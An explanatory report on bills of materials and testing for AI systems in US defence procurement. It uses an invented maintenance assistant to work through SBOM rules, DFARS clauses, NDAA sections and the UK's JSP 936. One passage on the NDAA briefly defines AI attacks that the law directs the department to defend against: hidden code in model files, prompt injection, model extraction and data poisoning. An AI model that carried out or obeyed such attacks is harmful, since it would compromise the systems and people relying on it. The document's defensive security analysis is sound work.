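# Bills of materials and testing for AI models in defence procurement

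## Background: the parts of an AI system and the evidence a military buyer asks for

Armed forces increasingly buy AI systems from firms that did not train the models inside them. A military buyer can ask such a firm for two kinds of evidence. A bill of materials records the system's parts and where each came from. Test and evaluation, with the related work of verification and validation, produce evidence of how the system behaves. Engineers developed both practices for products that people designed piece by piece, and both need some rethinking when the most important piece is a model that learned its behaviour from data.

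### A maintenance assistant and its parts

An army that wants to spare its mechanics the paper manuals might buy an AI assistant from a small software firm. When a mechanic types that a vehicle's radio powers up but will not transmit, the assistant searches the digitised manuals for passages about that fault. It passes them, with the question, to a large language model, which learned from enormous amounts of text and writes text in reply. The model writes an answer with the repair steps and a page reference. Rather than train this model itself, the software firm downloaded a general-purpose model (one trained for many uses, which others adapt or build on) from a much larger AI company. The firm runs the model on computers rented from a cloud provider.

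The purchase is invented, but the US Army has a similar tool, called AI-Assisted Maintenance. Lawrence (2026), in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*, reports that it covers 200 to 250 technical manuals and that roughly 4,000 users have sent in feedback. The Army developed that tool itself, so an example from civil aviation is a closer match for the split between companies. Textron Aviation built an assistant over 60,000 pages of maintenance documents on a cloud service that supplies OpenAI's models, according to Microsoft's *Textron Aviation enhances maintenance efficiency with Azure AI* (2025). These tools appeal to buyers mostly because they save time. Jo (2025), in *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search*, found that a search tool for aircraft manuals cut the time to look up a task from 6–15 minutes to 18 seconds.

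Armed forces also use general-purpose models with little modification. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, launched a version of ChatGPT for work with sensitive but unclassified information.

The invented assistant has five main parts, and different parties control them.

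| Part | What it is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs | The AI company produced them; the software firm chose the version and holds a copy |
| Training data | The text and other examples from which the model learned | The AI company |
| Serving software | The programs that load the weights, feed questions in and return answers | The software firm and the cloud provider, often with open-source code from other people |
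| Document store | The digitised manuals and the index for searching them | The army owns the manuals; the software firm digitises and indexes them |
| User interface | The web page or app on the mechanic's tablet | The software firm |

The army owns nothing in this table except its manuals. It has the least control over the weights and the training data. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the traditional data rights in a contract might not routinely give the government access to the data behind a model. The army would have even less control if the software firm had bought access to the model over a network instead of downloading it, because the AI company would then keep the weights and could replace them without the software firm changing anything.

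### Developer, fine-tuner, deployer, host

Four roles recur in the rules for such purchases. A developer trains a model. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task. A deployer puts a model that someone else trained to use in a product or service. A host stores or runs a model for others. In the example, the AI company is the developer, the software firm is the deployer, the cloud provider is the host, and there is no fine-tuner yet. If the software firm then trained the model on ten years of repair records, it would be both a fine-tuner and a deployer, because roles depend on the work a company does and one company can hold several.

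Official texts draw these distinctions slightly differently. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law (the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA), lists development, deployment, storage and hosting, but does not mention fine-tuning separately. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a group of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, counts companies that fine-tune a model among its possible producers. On that reading, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model cannot present itself as merely a user of it.

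Sales language further blurs the distinction between fine-tuning a model and giving it documents to consult. In MS&T's *Unlocking AI’s Potential for Military Maintenance Training*, an executive of HTX Labs, a firm with a prototype assistant for aircraft such as the B-52, describes "training the AI model" with the latest technical orders, the US Air Force's term for its manuals. That could mean fine-tuning or loading the manuals into a document store. The difference matters to a buyer because fine-tuning produces new weights, so test results for the original model no longer establish how the new one behaves. Fine-tuning also adds a link to the model's lineage, the chain of earlier models and datasets from which the model derives. Loading a manual into a document store doesn't change the weights, and a corrected page takes effect as soon as someone loads it.

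### Why reading the source code is not enough

A patient reviewer of conventional software can find the lines of code that explain why a program did something. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI, states that programmers write the decision logic of conventional systems by hand, while AI systems derive theirs from patterns in training data. The department's guidebook calls older, rule-based AI "just software" for testing purposes and reserves its special methods for machine learning, where a model learns a procedure from examples.

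A model stores what it has learned in its weights, which nobody can read line by line. The guidebook mentions a language model with 70 billion parameters, which are essentially its weights. Reading one number a second would take a reviewer more than 2,000 years and explain little, because the individual numbers generally have no straightforward meaning. The code that runs the model is short by comparison, but it reveals little about how the model behaves. The same serving software can often run quite different models, so a firm can change an assistant's behaviour completely by swapping one weights file for another.

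Suppose the assistant tells a mechanic to tighten a bolt to 54 newton metres when the correct figure is 45. The model may have garbled a correct passage, the search may have retrieved the manual for a similar vehicle, the scanner may have misread a table, or the manual itself may be wrong. A reviewer could find no faults in the serving software in any of these cases.

The Army's developers have encountered at least two of these problems. An Army officer told Lawrence that early versions of the tool produced "a lot of hallucinations", meaning fabricated answers, and that the team reduced them by making the AI pull its material directly from the publications. The manuals themselves also contain errors and omissions. *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers* (Chmielewski, 2026) describes an internal dashboard that ranks the problems users flag. It reveals faults in the manuals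 quickly, and the Army expects to correct some that are decades old.

Code review is still useful. The serving software can have security holes like any other program, and an attacker can get in through one without understanding the weights.

### The bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions, suppliers and dependencies. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US civilian cybersecurity agency and its partners, compares it to a nested list of ingredients, in which each component may have subcomponents, and those may have their own. The nesting is useful because the maintenance assistant's serving software might include an open-source library only because another library, which the software firm did choose, depends on it. When someone discovers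 a flaw in that library, an army with SBOMs for its software can search them for the library's name and version instead of having to contact its suppliers.

The SBOM became part of US government buying largely because of the SolarWinds attack. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had inserted malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' network-management software, which US agencies had then installed. On 12 May 2021 President Biden signed an executive order that the White House presented as a direct response to such incidents, according to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain*. The order, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021), called for guidance on providing purchasers with an SBOM for each product and gave the Commerce Department 60 days to publish the minimum contents of an SBOM. The first version appeared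 that July. CISA and agencies from 13 other countries replaced it in July 2026.

An AI bill of materials extends the SBOM to the models, datasets, settings and sometimes hardware of an AI system. The ordinary SBOM is still needed because, as the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group points out, AI systems are also software systems. For the maintenance assistant, the extended record would name the language model and its version, developer and lineage. It would also include a hash of the weights file, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. If the army hashes the file on the cloud provider's machines and gets the same code, that file is identical to the one described in the record.

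A bill of materials therefore lists what is in a system and who supplied it. Even a complete and accurate one for the maintenance assistant would not reveal the wrong bolt setting.

### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

To test a system is to collect data on how it performs, and to evaluate it is to judge from those data whether it meets its purpose. If testers put 500 questions to an AI assistant and record that it answers 470 correctly, they have tested it. Deciding whether the 30 wrong answers are tolerable is evaluation, and depends on whether they concern the colour of a cable or the pressure in a brake line.

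Verification asks whether the system meets its written specification, and validation asks whether it meets the user's actual need. A system can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the contract calls for the correct manual page in 95 of every 100 answers, and the software firm checks this with tidy questions that give full part numbers. The assistant passes. Then it goes to a motor pool, where mechanics describe faults in slang and half-sentences, and the search finds nothing. Verification succeeded because the specification left out how mechanics talk, and only validation would have caught the omission. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation dataset", which they use to tune a model during development. That is a different thing, and a firm that reports good validation results may mean no more than this.)

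Developmental testing looks for faults during development and confirms that the system meets its specifications. Operational testing has typical users try the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it works for its mission. In mid-2026 the Army team took its maintenance tool to the National Training Center in California, where mechanics tried it while their brigade prepared for an exercise. The setting was about as realistic as peacetime allows, but by Chmielewski's account members of the tool's own team walked the soldiers through it, which makes the visit a demonstration rather than an operational test. In the same article, Chmielewski writes that human oversight keeps the tool "100 percent accurate", but gives no measurement to support this. A buyer would want to know how many questions the testers asked and who wrote them.

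It matters who wrote the test questions, because a developer who has seen them can, deliberately or not, prepare a model for them. Testers therefore keep an independent test dataset, which they withhold from the developer and which shares no examples with the training data. Developers' own results usually reach the buyer in a model card, a short document on a model's intended use, limits and measured performance. A data card is the equivalent document for a dataset. Both help testers decide where to look for problems, though the developer has normally chosen what goes into them.

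Test results can become outdated. *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance making strides in FY26* (Chmielewski, 2026) reports that the Army's tool moved to a different data platform and gained a new user interface within months of its first release. Results from before the move describe a system that soldiers no longer use. Drift is a change in incoming data or model behaviour after fielding that makes earlier test results less reliable. It can happen even when nobody changes the system, for example when a new vehicle arrives and half the mechanics' questions are about it.

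A buyer needs both the record and the test. A test report applies to only one version of a system, and without a record of versions and hashes the army cannot tell whether its mechanics are using the tested version. Good answers about radios also don't show whether the model was derived from one whose supplier the army is not allowed to use.

### The American offices involved

In its manual on operational testing, the Department of Defense gives these officials and organisations, among others, a part in the work:

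- The programme manager runs the purchase, and must make sure that testers can get at the training data and the model's technical specifications.
- The Chief Information Officer coordinates operational testing with the Department's cybersecurity programmes.
- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on AI for the whole Department, including methods for testing it.
- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing, and approves any exceptions to the manual for programmes on an oversight list.
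- The operational test agencies plan and carry out the operational tests.

The Department has excluded generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from this manual until test procedures for it mature. The maintenance assistant is therefore excluded, because it uses a language model to write its answers.

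## Establishing which rules bind a contract

A firm that sells an AI system to the US military gets most of its duties from the contract it signs. Congress can order the Department of Defense to write a rule, and a senior official can order staff to demand a document, but the firm usually doesn't have to act until the requirement appears in a solicitation (the department's call for bids) or a contract clause. Commentary on military AI often fails to distinguish these stages, so a small firm relying on it could waste effort complying with rules that do not exist.

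A bidder first needs to know each rule's legal status. Some rules are in force. Congress has ordered the department to write others, and those orders are law even if the rules do not exist yet. The rest are proposals in bills and drafts. The list changes quickly. Between January and July 2026, the White House withdrew one set of software security rules and the Pentagon suspended part of another.

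### In force: the Army's memo on SBOMs

The U.S. Army's *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024) is one of the most direct rules on bills of materials. Douglas Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, signed it on 16 August 2024. It requires programme offices to put language into new contracts that obliges vendors to generate and deliver SBOMs. The offices must also make sure that this language passes down to subcontractors at all levels. The policy binds the programme offices and reaches vendors only through their contracts.

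The memo covers five of the department's buying routes, from urgent purchases to business systems. It applies to software the government paid for, software a contractor developed with its own money, and commercial software, including open-source code. The programme office has to state in the solicitation what the SBOM should contain and which licence rights the Army needs over it. Delivery of the SBOM is only the first part of what the Army intends, because the office then has to store the SBOMs and monitor them for vulnerabilities.

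For off-the-shelf products, the offices need an SBOM only where one is commercially available, so the maker of a standard product that has never published one may not have to supply it. The memo also leaves out cloud services "at this time", which could exempt the whole maintenance assistant. The software firm must supply an SBOM if it delivers a program that the army installs on its own machines, but the memo's wording suggests that it need not if it sells access to the same program running on rented computers. This exemption is awkward because a firm can change a hosted system without the army noticing.

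The memo does not mention AI models either, so a vendor could probably satisfy it by listing every library in the serving software, without giving any information about the language model's lineage. In December 2023 the Army asked industry about a bill of materials for AI algorithms, as part of an AI programme called Project Linchpin. Federal News Network's *Army set to require SBOMs for new software by early next year* reports that the Army then decided against a formal policy and turned to model cards.

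The Army gave itself 90 days to produce guidance and sample contract language, and programme offices then had another 90 days to start using it. The Army expected the contract rules to be in place by February 2025, according to *Army's Doug Bush Signs Memo to Require Software Bills of Materials* (Edwards, 2024).

It is unclear whether the memo still applies, because several documents it cites are no longer in force. The White House rescinded two in January 2026, and the Army replaced a third, its directive on supply chain risk for weapon systems, in late 2025. The replacement, the U.S. Army's *Army Dir 2025-26 Supply Chain Risk Management for Weapon Systems* (2025), mainly reissued the old policy without its references to climate change. It directs the acquisition chief to draft recommended contract language and to consider deliverables such as a bill of materials. It also calls for a new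 regulation within two years.

None of this cancels the SBOM memo, which by its terms stays in effect until the Army supersedes it, rescinds it or incorporates it into a regulation. A bidder should treat the memo as in force and ask the contracting officer to confirm, since it could be incorporated into the regulation due by late 2027.

### In force: the White House's looser policy on software security

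Until January 2026, federal agencies had to obtain a signed "self-attestation" from the producer before using certain third-party software. On this common form from CISA, the producer vouched for its own secure development practices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, ended the requirement on 23 January (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026).

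The new memo, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and faults it for neglecting insecure hardware. Each agency must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware, and develop security policies that suit its own risks. The attestation form is now optional. Agencies may also require producers by contract to supply a current SBOM on request.

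The Army can therefore still demand SBOMs, though a government-wide rule no longer supports it. Suppliers lose some paperwork but also some predictability, because two agencies can now ask for quite different evidence about the same product. OMB goes further than the Army on cloud services. It says an agency that adopts the SBOM term for a cloud platform should specify that the SBOM covers the runtime production environment, meaning the software running when customers use the service. For the maintenance assistant, the SBOM would then include the software running on the rented computers.

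OMB's memo refers agencies to CISA's 2025 draft of the minimum elements for an SBOM. The final version replaced that draft in July 2026, so contract writers should check the memo's references before copying them.

### In force: the DFARS clauses

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) is the set of rules that imposes duties through US defence contracts. The codified text may not be the version that applies, because the Department of War is rewriting its procurement rules and has told contracting officers to use new versions in the meantime. It does this through a class deviation, an instruction to depart from the published regulation for a class of contracts. *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* contains the current DFARS part on information security and supply chains. It remains in effect until the department rescinds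 it or incorporates it into the regulations.

One section of that part applies to contractors and subcontractors whose computers hold or transmit "covered defense information" (roughly, sensitive but unclassified information that the government requires them to protect). They must meet specified network security requirements and report cyber incidents. DFARS 252.204-7012, the clause that has long imposed these duties, relies on a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Military technical manuals often contain such information, so a software company that digitises them for a maintenance assistant should expect the clause in its contract, whatever model it uses.

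Another section, on supply chain risk, applies only to technology for national security systems. These include classified systems and systems for intelligence, military command and control, and weapons. The definition excludes routine business applications, such as logistics. The maintenance assistant could fall inside or outside the definition. An app that finds pages in unclassified manuals looks like logistics software, but a version built into a vehicle's diagnostic computer might count as part of a weapon system.

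If a system is classified as a national security system, the Secretary of Defense or the secretary of a military service can exclude a supplier over supply chain risk, or direct a contractor to exclude a particular source from its subcontracts. The secretary must first obtain a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on an intelligence risk assessment. The secretary must also find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. If the secretary also limits disclosure of the reasons, the excluded firm cannot contest the decision through a bid protest or in federal court. A deployer that depends on one AI company's model could lose its product because of a decision about that company.

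The same part of the DFARS bars contracts with Chinese military companies. Section 1532 of the FY2026 NDAA prohibits the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources.

### In force: what remains of CMMC

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's scheme for assessing whether contractors protect information as their contracts require. In Phase I, which began in November 2025, firms mostly assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, Phase II would have required many of them to pass an inspection by an outside assessor. On 13 July the Department of War (2026) suspended Phase II with immediate effect and announced a review of the whole scheme, but kept the Phase I self-assessments. The department wants faster purchasing and lower barriers for small and non-traditional suppliers.

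The suspension removed an outside check but not the underlying duties. A firm that handles covered defense information still has to secure its network, and one that knowingly overstates its own assessment results can face liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. But the buyer now has to rely more on the firm's word. The suspension saves small AI companies the cost of an outside assessment, which they would have to pay before earning anything from their first contract.

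CMMC in any case assesses how a contractor handles information, not how well its product works.

### In force: Software Fast Track

Before software can run on a military network, an official normally has to review evidence of its security and grant it an "authorisation to operate". This can take many months. In April 2025 Katherine Arrington, then performing the duties of the department's Chief Information Officer, launched the Software Fast Track to shorten the wait. Arrington's memo began a 90-day effort to design the new process, with clearer requirements for cybersecurity and supply chains and a way to share security information.

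Under the plan Arrington described, a vendor would upload SBOMs for its test and production environments, and one from a third party. Automated tools would review the material, and software that passed could receive a provisional authorisation without waiting for a person to read everything. The third-party SBOM is notable because the Army's memo accepts the vendor's own list.

Software Fast Track is an approach to approving software, so it applies when a supplier seeks permission to run its product. A firm whose signed contract has no SBOM clause can still need an SBOM to get its product onto the network. It should ask which approval route the programme intends to use before it prices the work. Because the approach was designed for software in general, a clean SBOM may speed up approval of the assistant's serving software but provide very little information about the assistant's model.

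For testing, the main text in force is the operational testing manual, DoDM 5000.101, which directs the department's own officials.

### Ordered by law: a security policy and a security framework

The FY2026 NDAA became law on 18 December 2025. Three of its sections require the department to write AI rules that could eventually change what a supplier has to provide.

Section 1512 concerns the department's own security. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a copy of the text in a public archive of AI laws, gives the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for all its AI. The policy must address threats specific to such systems, including these:

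- Model serialisation attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in a saved model file.
- Prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains instructions that its operator never intended.
- Model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model's abilities or weights, for example by sending it many questions.

The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The standards' stated purpose is to protect systems against corruption and unauthorised manipulation, so they need not cover whether an assistant's answers are correct.

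Section 1512 also orders a review of how well the department's AI security practices work, with a report due to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must cover the risks from authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern.

Section 1513 is particularly relevant to suppliers. It requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires, and requires the department to put those standards into contracts. The text from U.S. Congress defines the covered technology to include source code, model weights, development methods, the data used to develop a system and the software used to evaluate its trustworthiness. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, theft, and supply chain risks such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning (planting harmful examples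 in training data). It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

The strictest requirements are for the most capable AI systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to target. Contractors working on those systems would need protection similar to what national security systems receive. The section calls for proportionate requirements for other contractors, and a separate clause directs the department to fit the rules to each firm's role.

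The section requires the department to build the framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of existing schemes, including CMMC. It also requires the department to amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to make contractors follow the framework. Extending existing schemes became a less certain route into contracts in July 2026, when the department put CMMC under review. The second requirement is open-ended, since "other similar action" might mean a class deviation or another instrument that reaches contracts faster than a full amendment.

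Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule, only for a progress update to Congress, due 180 days after enactment. It also does not mention a bill of materials. A framework that covers supply chains could easily include one, but section 1513 does not currently require it.

Relying on summaries of the Act instead of its text is risky. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1512 as covering counterfeit parts and data poisoning and as an extension of existing frameworks, but that wording belongs to section 1513. The error matters to suppliers because only section 1513 orders new duties for contractors.

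### Ordered by law: a common way to assess models

Section 1533 comes closest to a general rule on testing AI models. It requires the department to form a cross-functional team, drawn from several offices, under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the team's main task as developing a standardised framework for assessing the models the department uses. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, development documentation, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department is considering buying.

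The dates run over several years:

- 1 June 2026: the department establishes the team.
- 1 January 2027: it designates leads for particular functions and subjects.
- 1 June 2027: the team completes the assessment framework.
- 1 January 2028: the department finishes assessing its major AI systems.

A "major" system has at least 500 users a year in the department. The definition excludes systems that are used only for research, development or testing and have not entered operational use. The Army's own maintenance tool, which has thousands of users, would exceed the threshold, but an assistant that one brigade bought for 60 mechanics would not.

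Basumallik and colleagues object that user numbers are a poor guide to risk, because some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The objection is reasonable, since an AI that helps a dozen planners choose targets could do far more harm than one that helps thousands of clerks write emails. The section tells the team to set assessment levels by the risk of each use, which could correct for this, but the firm deadline for assessments applies only to major systems.

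Basumallik and colleagues also doubt that the timetable suits a field in which companies release new models many times a year. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to review its procurement processes within 120 days so that it could bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. That review was due in early October, eight months before the assessment framework. They find it unclear how the review and the framework will fit together. The department could easily get used to new buying procedures before it has agreed how to judge what it buys.

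### Whether the department met its deadlines

Four of these duties had fallen due by 8 December 2026: the team on 1 June, the security policy and the update on the framework on 16 June, and the security review on 31 August. It is unclear whether the department met any of these deadlines. The update, the review and the team's briefings go to congressional committees, and the law does not require the department to publish them, so their absence from the public record is only weak evidence that the department missed the deadlines.

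Progress may be slow. In July, after the June dates had passed, Basumallik and colleagues still discussed the section 1513 framework as work to come. They also reported that, as of 30 June, no public material showed whether the department had set up a separate AI committee, which was due by 1 April under section 1535. The department's leadership may not regard such rules as urgent. Basumallik and colleagues quote the phrase "speed wins" from a January 2026 strategy memo by Secretary Hegseth, and they expect that Congress will have to press for costs and risks to be weighed seriously.

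A supplier does not need to resolve this. The assessment framework is not due until June 2027, and the security framework will bind a supplier only once a contract includes its terms. Until then, a contracting officer who wants the same evidence can write a specific demand into the contract, and the supplier can negotiate over it.

### Proposed: the FY2027 defence bill

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the FY2027 NDAA. Negotiators had worked from a bill the Senate committee reported in June and one the House passed on 22 July. The negotiated text was not yet law, because both chambers still had to pass it and send it to the president. The version dated the same day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), left its bill number blank.

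Three headings in the title on research and testing bear on the evidence for AI systems, though they refer to testing in general and do not single out AI. Section 212 concerns the deputy directors of the office that oversees operational testing and the availability of its annual reports. Section 217 covers a test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs under the Test Resource Management Center, which is responsible for the department's test facilities. Section 218 would improve an existing requirement for an alternative testing pathway for designated programmes. If the Section 217 repository included results from AI tests, a later buyer might be able to see how a system had performed elsewhere, which would be more useful than another model card.

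Section 234 does name AI. It would set up a pilot of automated data security posture management tools, which find where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who can access them, and flag weak protection. The idea apparently began with an amendment in a House Armed Services Committee package that called for a three-year Army pilot to protect that service's AI systems. Such a pilot could help the army protect its document store and training data, but it would not test a model's answers.

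The FY2026 law's main AI provisions are in Title XV, which covers cyberspace. An early House Armed Services Committee draft of that title for FY2027 included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Section numbers and contents often change between a subcommittee's draft and the final bill, so firms that began preparing for either provision should check the negotiated Title XV for it.

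Other proposals are further from becoming law. One is an AI "functional" bill of materials. Another is a bipartisan Senate bill that would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

### The British approach: JSP 936

The British Ministry of Defence set out its main rules on AI in one policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), published in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an internal rulebook, whose first part contains directions that the ministry and the armed forces must follow. JSP 936 turns the five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022 into requirements that apply throughout an AI system's life, including its development, testing and use. It makes named senior officers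 responsible for putting the principles into practice and requires teams to assess ethical risks.

An American project team has to work out its duties from statutes, DFARS clauses, memos and manuals, while a British team can start from one document that covers safety, security, testing and ethics. The nearest American equivalent would be the framework required by section 1533, which is not due until 2027.

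JSP 936 gives suppliers less guidance, however, because it directs the ministry's own staff. A company takes on duties when a project team writes them into a contract, much as with the Army's SBOM memo. British defence safety practice also relies heavily on the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A firm selling the maintenance assistant in both countries might deliver an SBOM to the American buyer, then find that the British buyer wants an explanation of why mechanics can safely rely on the assistant's answers. The firm could use its test results for both buyers, but the SBOM alone would do little to meet the British request.

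### The rules compared

| Rule | Status on 8 December 2026 | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army SBOM memo (August 2024) | In force by its own terms | Army programme offices; vendors and subcontractors through contracts | SBOMs for covered software; cloud services exempt, off-the-shelf products only where an SBOM is available |
| OMB memo M-26-05 (January 2026) | In force | Federal agencies | An inventory and risk-based security policies; attestations and SBOM terms are optional |
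| DFARS safeguarding rules | In force | Contractors and subcontractors that hold covered defense information | Network security and reports of cyber incidents |
| DFARS supply chain risk rules | In force | Suppliers of technology for national security systems | Management of supply chain risk; the department may exclude a source |
| CMMC Phase I | In force | Contractors whose contracts include it | Self-assessment of cybersecurity |
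| CMMC Phase II | Suspended since 13 July 2026 | Nobody at present | Would have required outside assessment for many contractors |
| Software Fast Track | Approach launched in 2025 | Vendors that seek approval through it | SBOMs, including one from a third party, under the plan described at launch |
| FY2026 NDAA, section 1512 | Ordered; unclear whether the department met the June and August 2026 deadlines | The department | An AI security policy and a review of current practice |
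| FY2026 NDAA, section 1513 | Ordered; no deadline for the framework, and unclear whether the June 2026 update reached Congress | The department now; AI contractors once it acts | A security framework, then contract rules to apply it |
| FY2026 NDAA, section 1533 | Ordered; team due June 2026 (unclear whether met), framework due June 2027 | The department | A common framework for assessing AI models |
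| FY2027 NDAA | Proposed; negotiated text released, not enacted | Nobody yet | Provisions on test facilities and pathways, and a pilot on data security for AI |
| JSP 936 (November 2024) | In force in the United Kingdom | The Ministry of Defence and armed forces; suppliers through contracts | Named responsibility, ethical risk assessment and assurance throughout a system's life |

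## Writing the bill of materials for an AI system

An AI bill of materials starts with the ordinary software around the model. Tools can list most of that software automatically, and buyers already know how to use the list. The entries for models and data take more work, because someone usually has to write them from documents or memory.

### The software part

CISA's 2026 minimum elements comprise 17 data fields, ten more than the 2021 version had. Eight of them describe each component:

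- its name, version and producer
- at least one identifier that a computer can look up
- its dependency relationship, meaning which other component includes it
- its licence
- its hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash

The other nine describe the SBOM itself. They cover who wrote it, when, with which tool, in which format, and at what stage of the software's development. These details can show that an SBOM is useless. For example, an SBOM last changed in March cannot describe a version that the firm built in June.

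Each component needs an identifier because names are ambiguous. One supplier may write "Pillow" and another "python-pillow" for the same image library. A package URL, one of the common identifiers that CISA recommends, removes this ambiguity. For example, `pkg:pypi/pillow@10.0.0` means version 10.0.0 of Pillow from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. A computer can match that string against a list of known flaws without human interpretation.

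The 2021 version covered only direct dependencies, the components that the software firm chose. The new one also covers transitive dependencies, which other components bring with them, however deeply nested. CISA explains that a buyer who does not find a component on the list should be able to conclude that a new flaw in that component does not affect the product. A list that is 95% complete does not allow this, because the army cannot tell whether the flawed library is in the missing 5%.

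When a field is empty, the author must state whether the information is unknown or withheld. The 2021 version did not make this distinction, which matters because a buyer can negotiate over withheld information but has to look elsewhere for unknown information.

CISA also allows an SBOM to exclude files that are not code. This is sensible for icons and help pages, but a supplier could read it as permission to leave out the weights file and the model's instructions, which largely determine how the assistant behaves. CISA accepts that AI systems may need further fields and refers readers to the G7 agencies' guidance.

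### Generating the list, and what each method misses

A firm can generate an SBOM before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a runnable program. CISA now requires the SBOM to state at which of these stages it was generated.

Before the build, a tool reads the source code and the files in which programmers declare the libraries they want. This is quick and shows what the programmers intended. But a declaration may allow any version above a certain number, so the list may not show which one the product contains. The tool can also miss code copied from another project, which CISA advises authors to record as a dependency, and libraries packed inside other libraries. In September 2023 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in libwebp, which reads a common image format. Pillow's ready-made packages contained a copy of libwebp, so a firm that used Pillow to process scanned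 manuals could have been exposed even if libwebp appeared nowhere in its own source files.

During the build, a tool records the components that go into the product, with exact versions. This usually gives the best list, but only someone with access to the build can produce it. It may still miss the contents of precompiled components and anything the program loads later.

After the build, a tool examines the finished program for traces of known components. A buyer can run the tool without the supplier's help, but its results are partly guesswork. It can miss a library if the build removed the library's identifying marks, or report the wrong version if the supplier repaired an old library instead of replacing it.

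All three methods can miss the model, because many serving programs download the weights the first time they start and the code contains only the model's name. If the code does not fix a version, two computers set up a month apart could run different weights. For a hosted assistant, the firm therefore also needs a list taken from the computers that answer mechanics' questions.

### Two lists of what AI adds

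The fullest list written for defence contracts comes from a failed proposal by Janelle Bynum, a Democratic representative from Oregon. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) set out an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" for the FY2027 NDAA. It would have required the Department of Defense to amend the DFARS to prohibit signing, renewing or extending a contract for goods or services that use AI until the contractor had submitted this record to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer.

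The ban had no minimum contract value and no exemption for commercial products, so even the seller of an office printer that uses AI to predict paper jams would have needed a record. It would have applied to existing suppliers when their contracts came up for renewal. The text had no provision for contractors who could not fill in a field. It also set no deadline for the ban, although it gave the department 180 days to apply its existing SBOM rules to the software in AI systems.

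Contractors would also have had to keep the record current enough to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request. Because the deadline ran from the request, a firm could have replaced the assistant's model in January and told nobody until the army asked in June. CISA is stricter and says each new version of the software should have a new SBOM. But it concedes that cloud services change so often that a constant stream of SBOMs could overwhelm both sides.

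The gap matters more as the department buys models faster. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, describes a January 2026 order to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, while security approval routinely takes three to six months. Even if the department only partly meets the 30-day target, a record written at the start of a contract could soon be several models out of date. A contracting officer could keep the 48-hour rule and also require the contractor to report any change of model before it takes effect.

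Bynum's amendment does not appear to have reached a vote. The House Rules Committee allowed members to offer only the amendments printed in its report. The list of floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* does not include Bynum's, and no entry mentions a bill of materials for AI. The House did adopt an amendment that would give certain critical contractors 72 hours to report Chinese-linked hardware, software or firmware on their networks. A firm that already had a good inventory could do this more easily. Negotiators sometimes add provisions that neither chamber voted on, so a version of Bynum's section could still be in Title XV of the December text, where Bynum wanted it. No such ban was in force on 8 December 2026.

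Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, recommends a standard AI bill of materials and lists the lack of one among the gaps that the FY2026 NDAA and the January order leave open.

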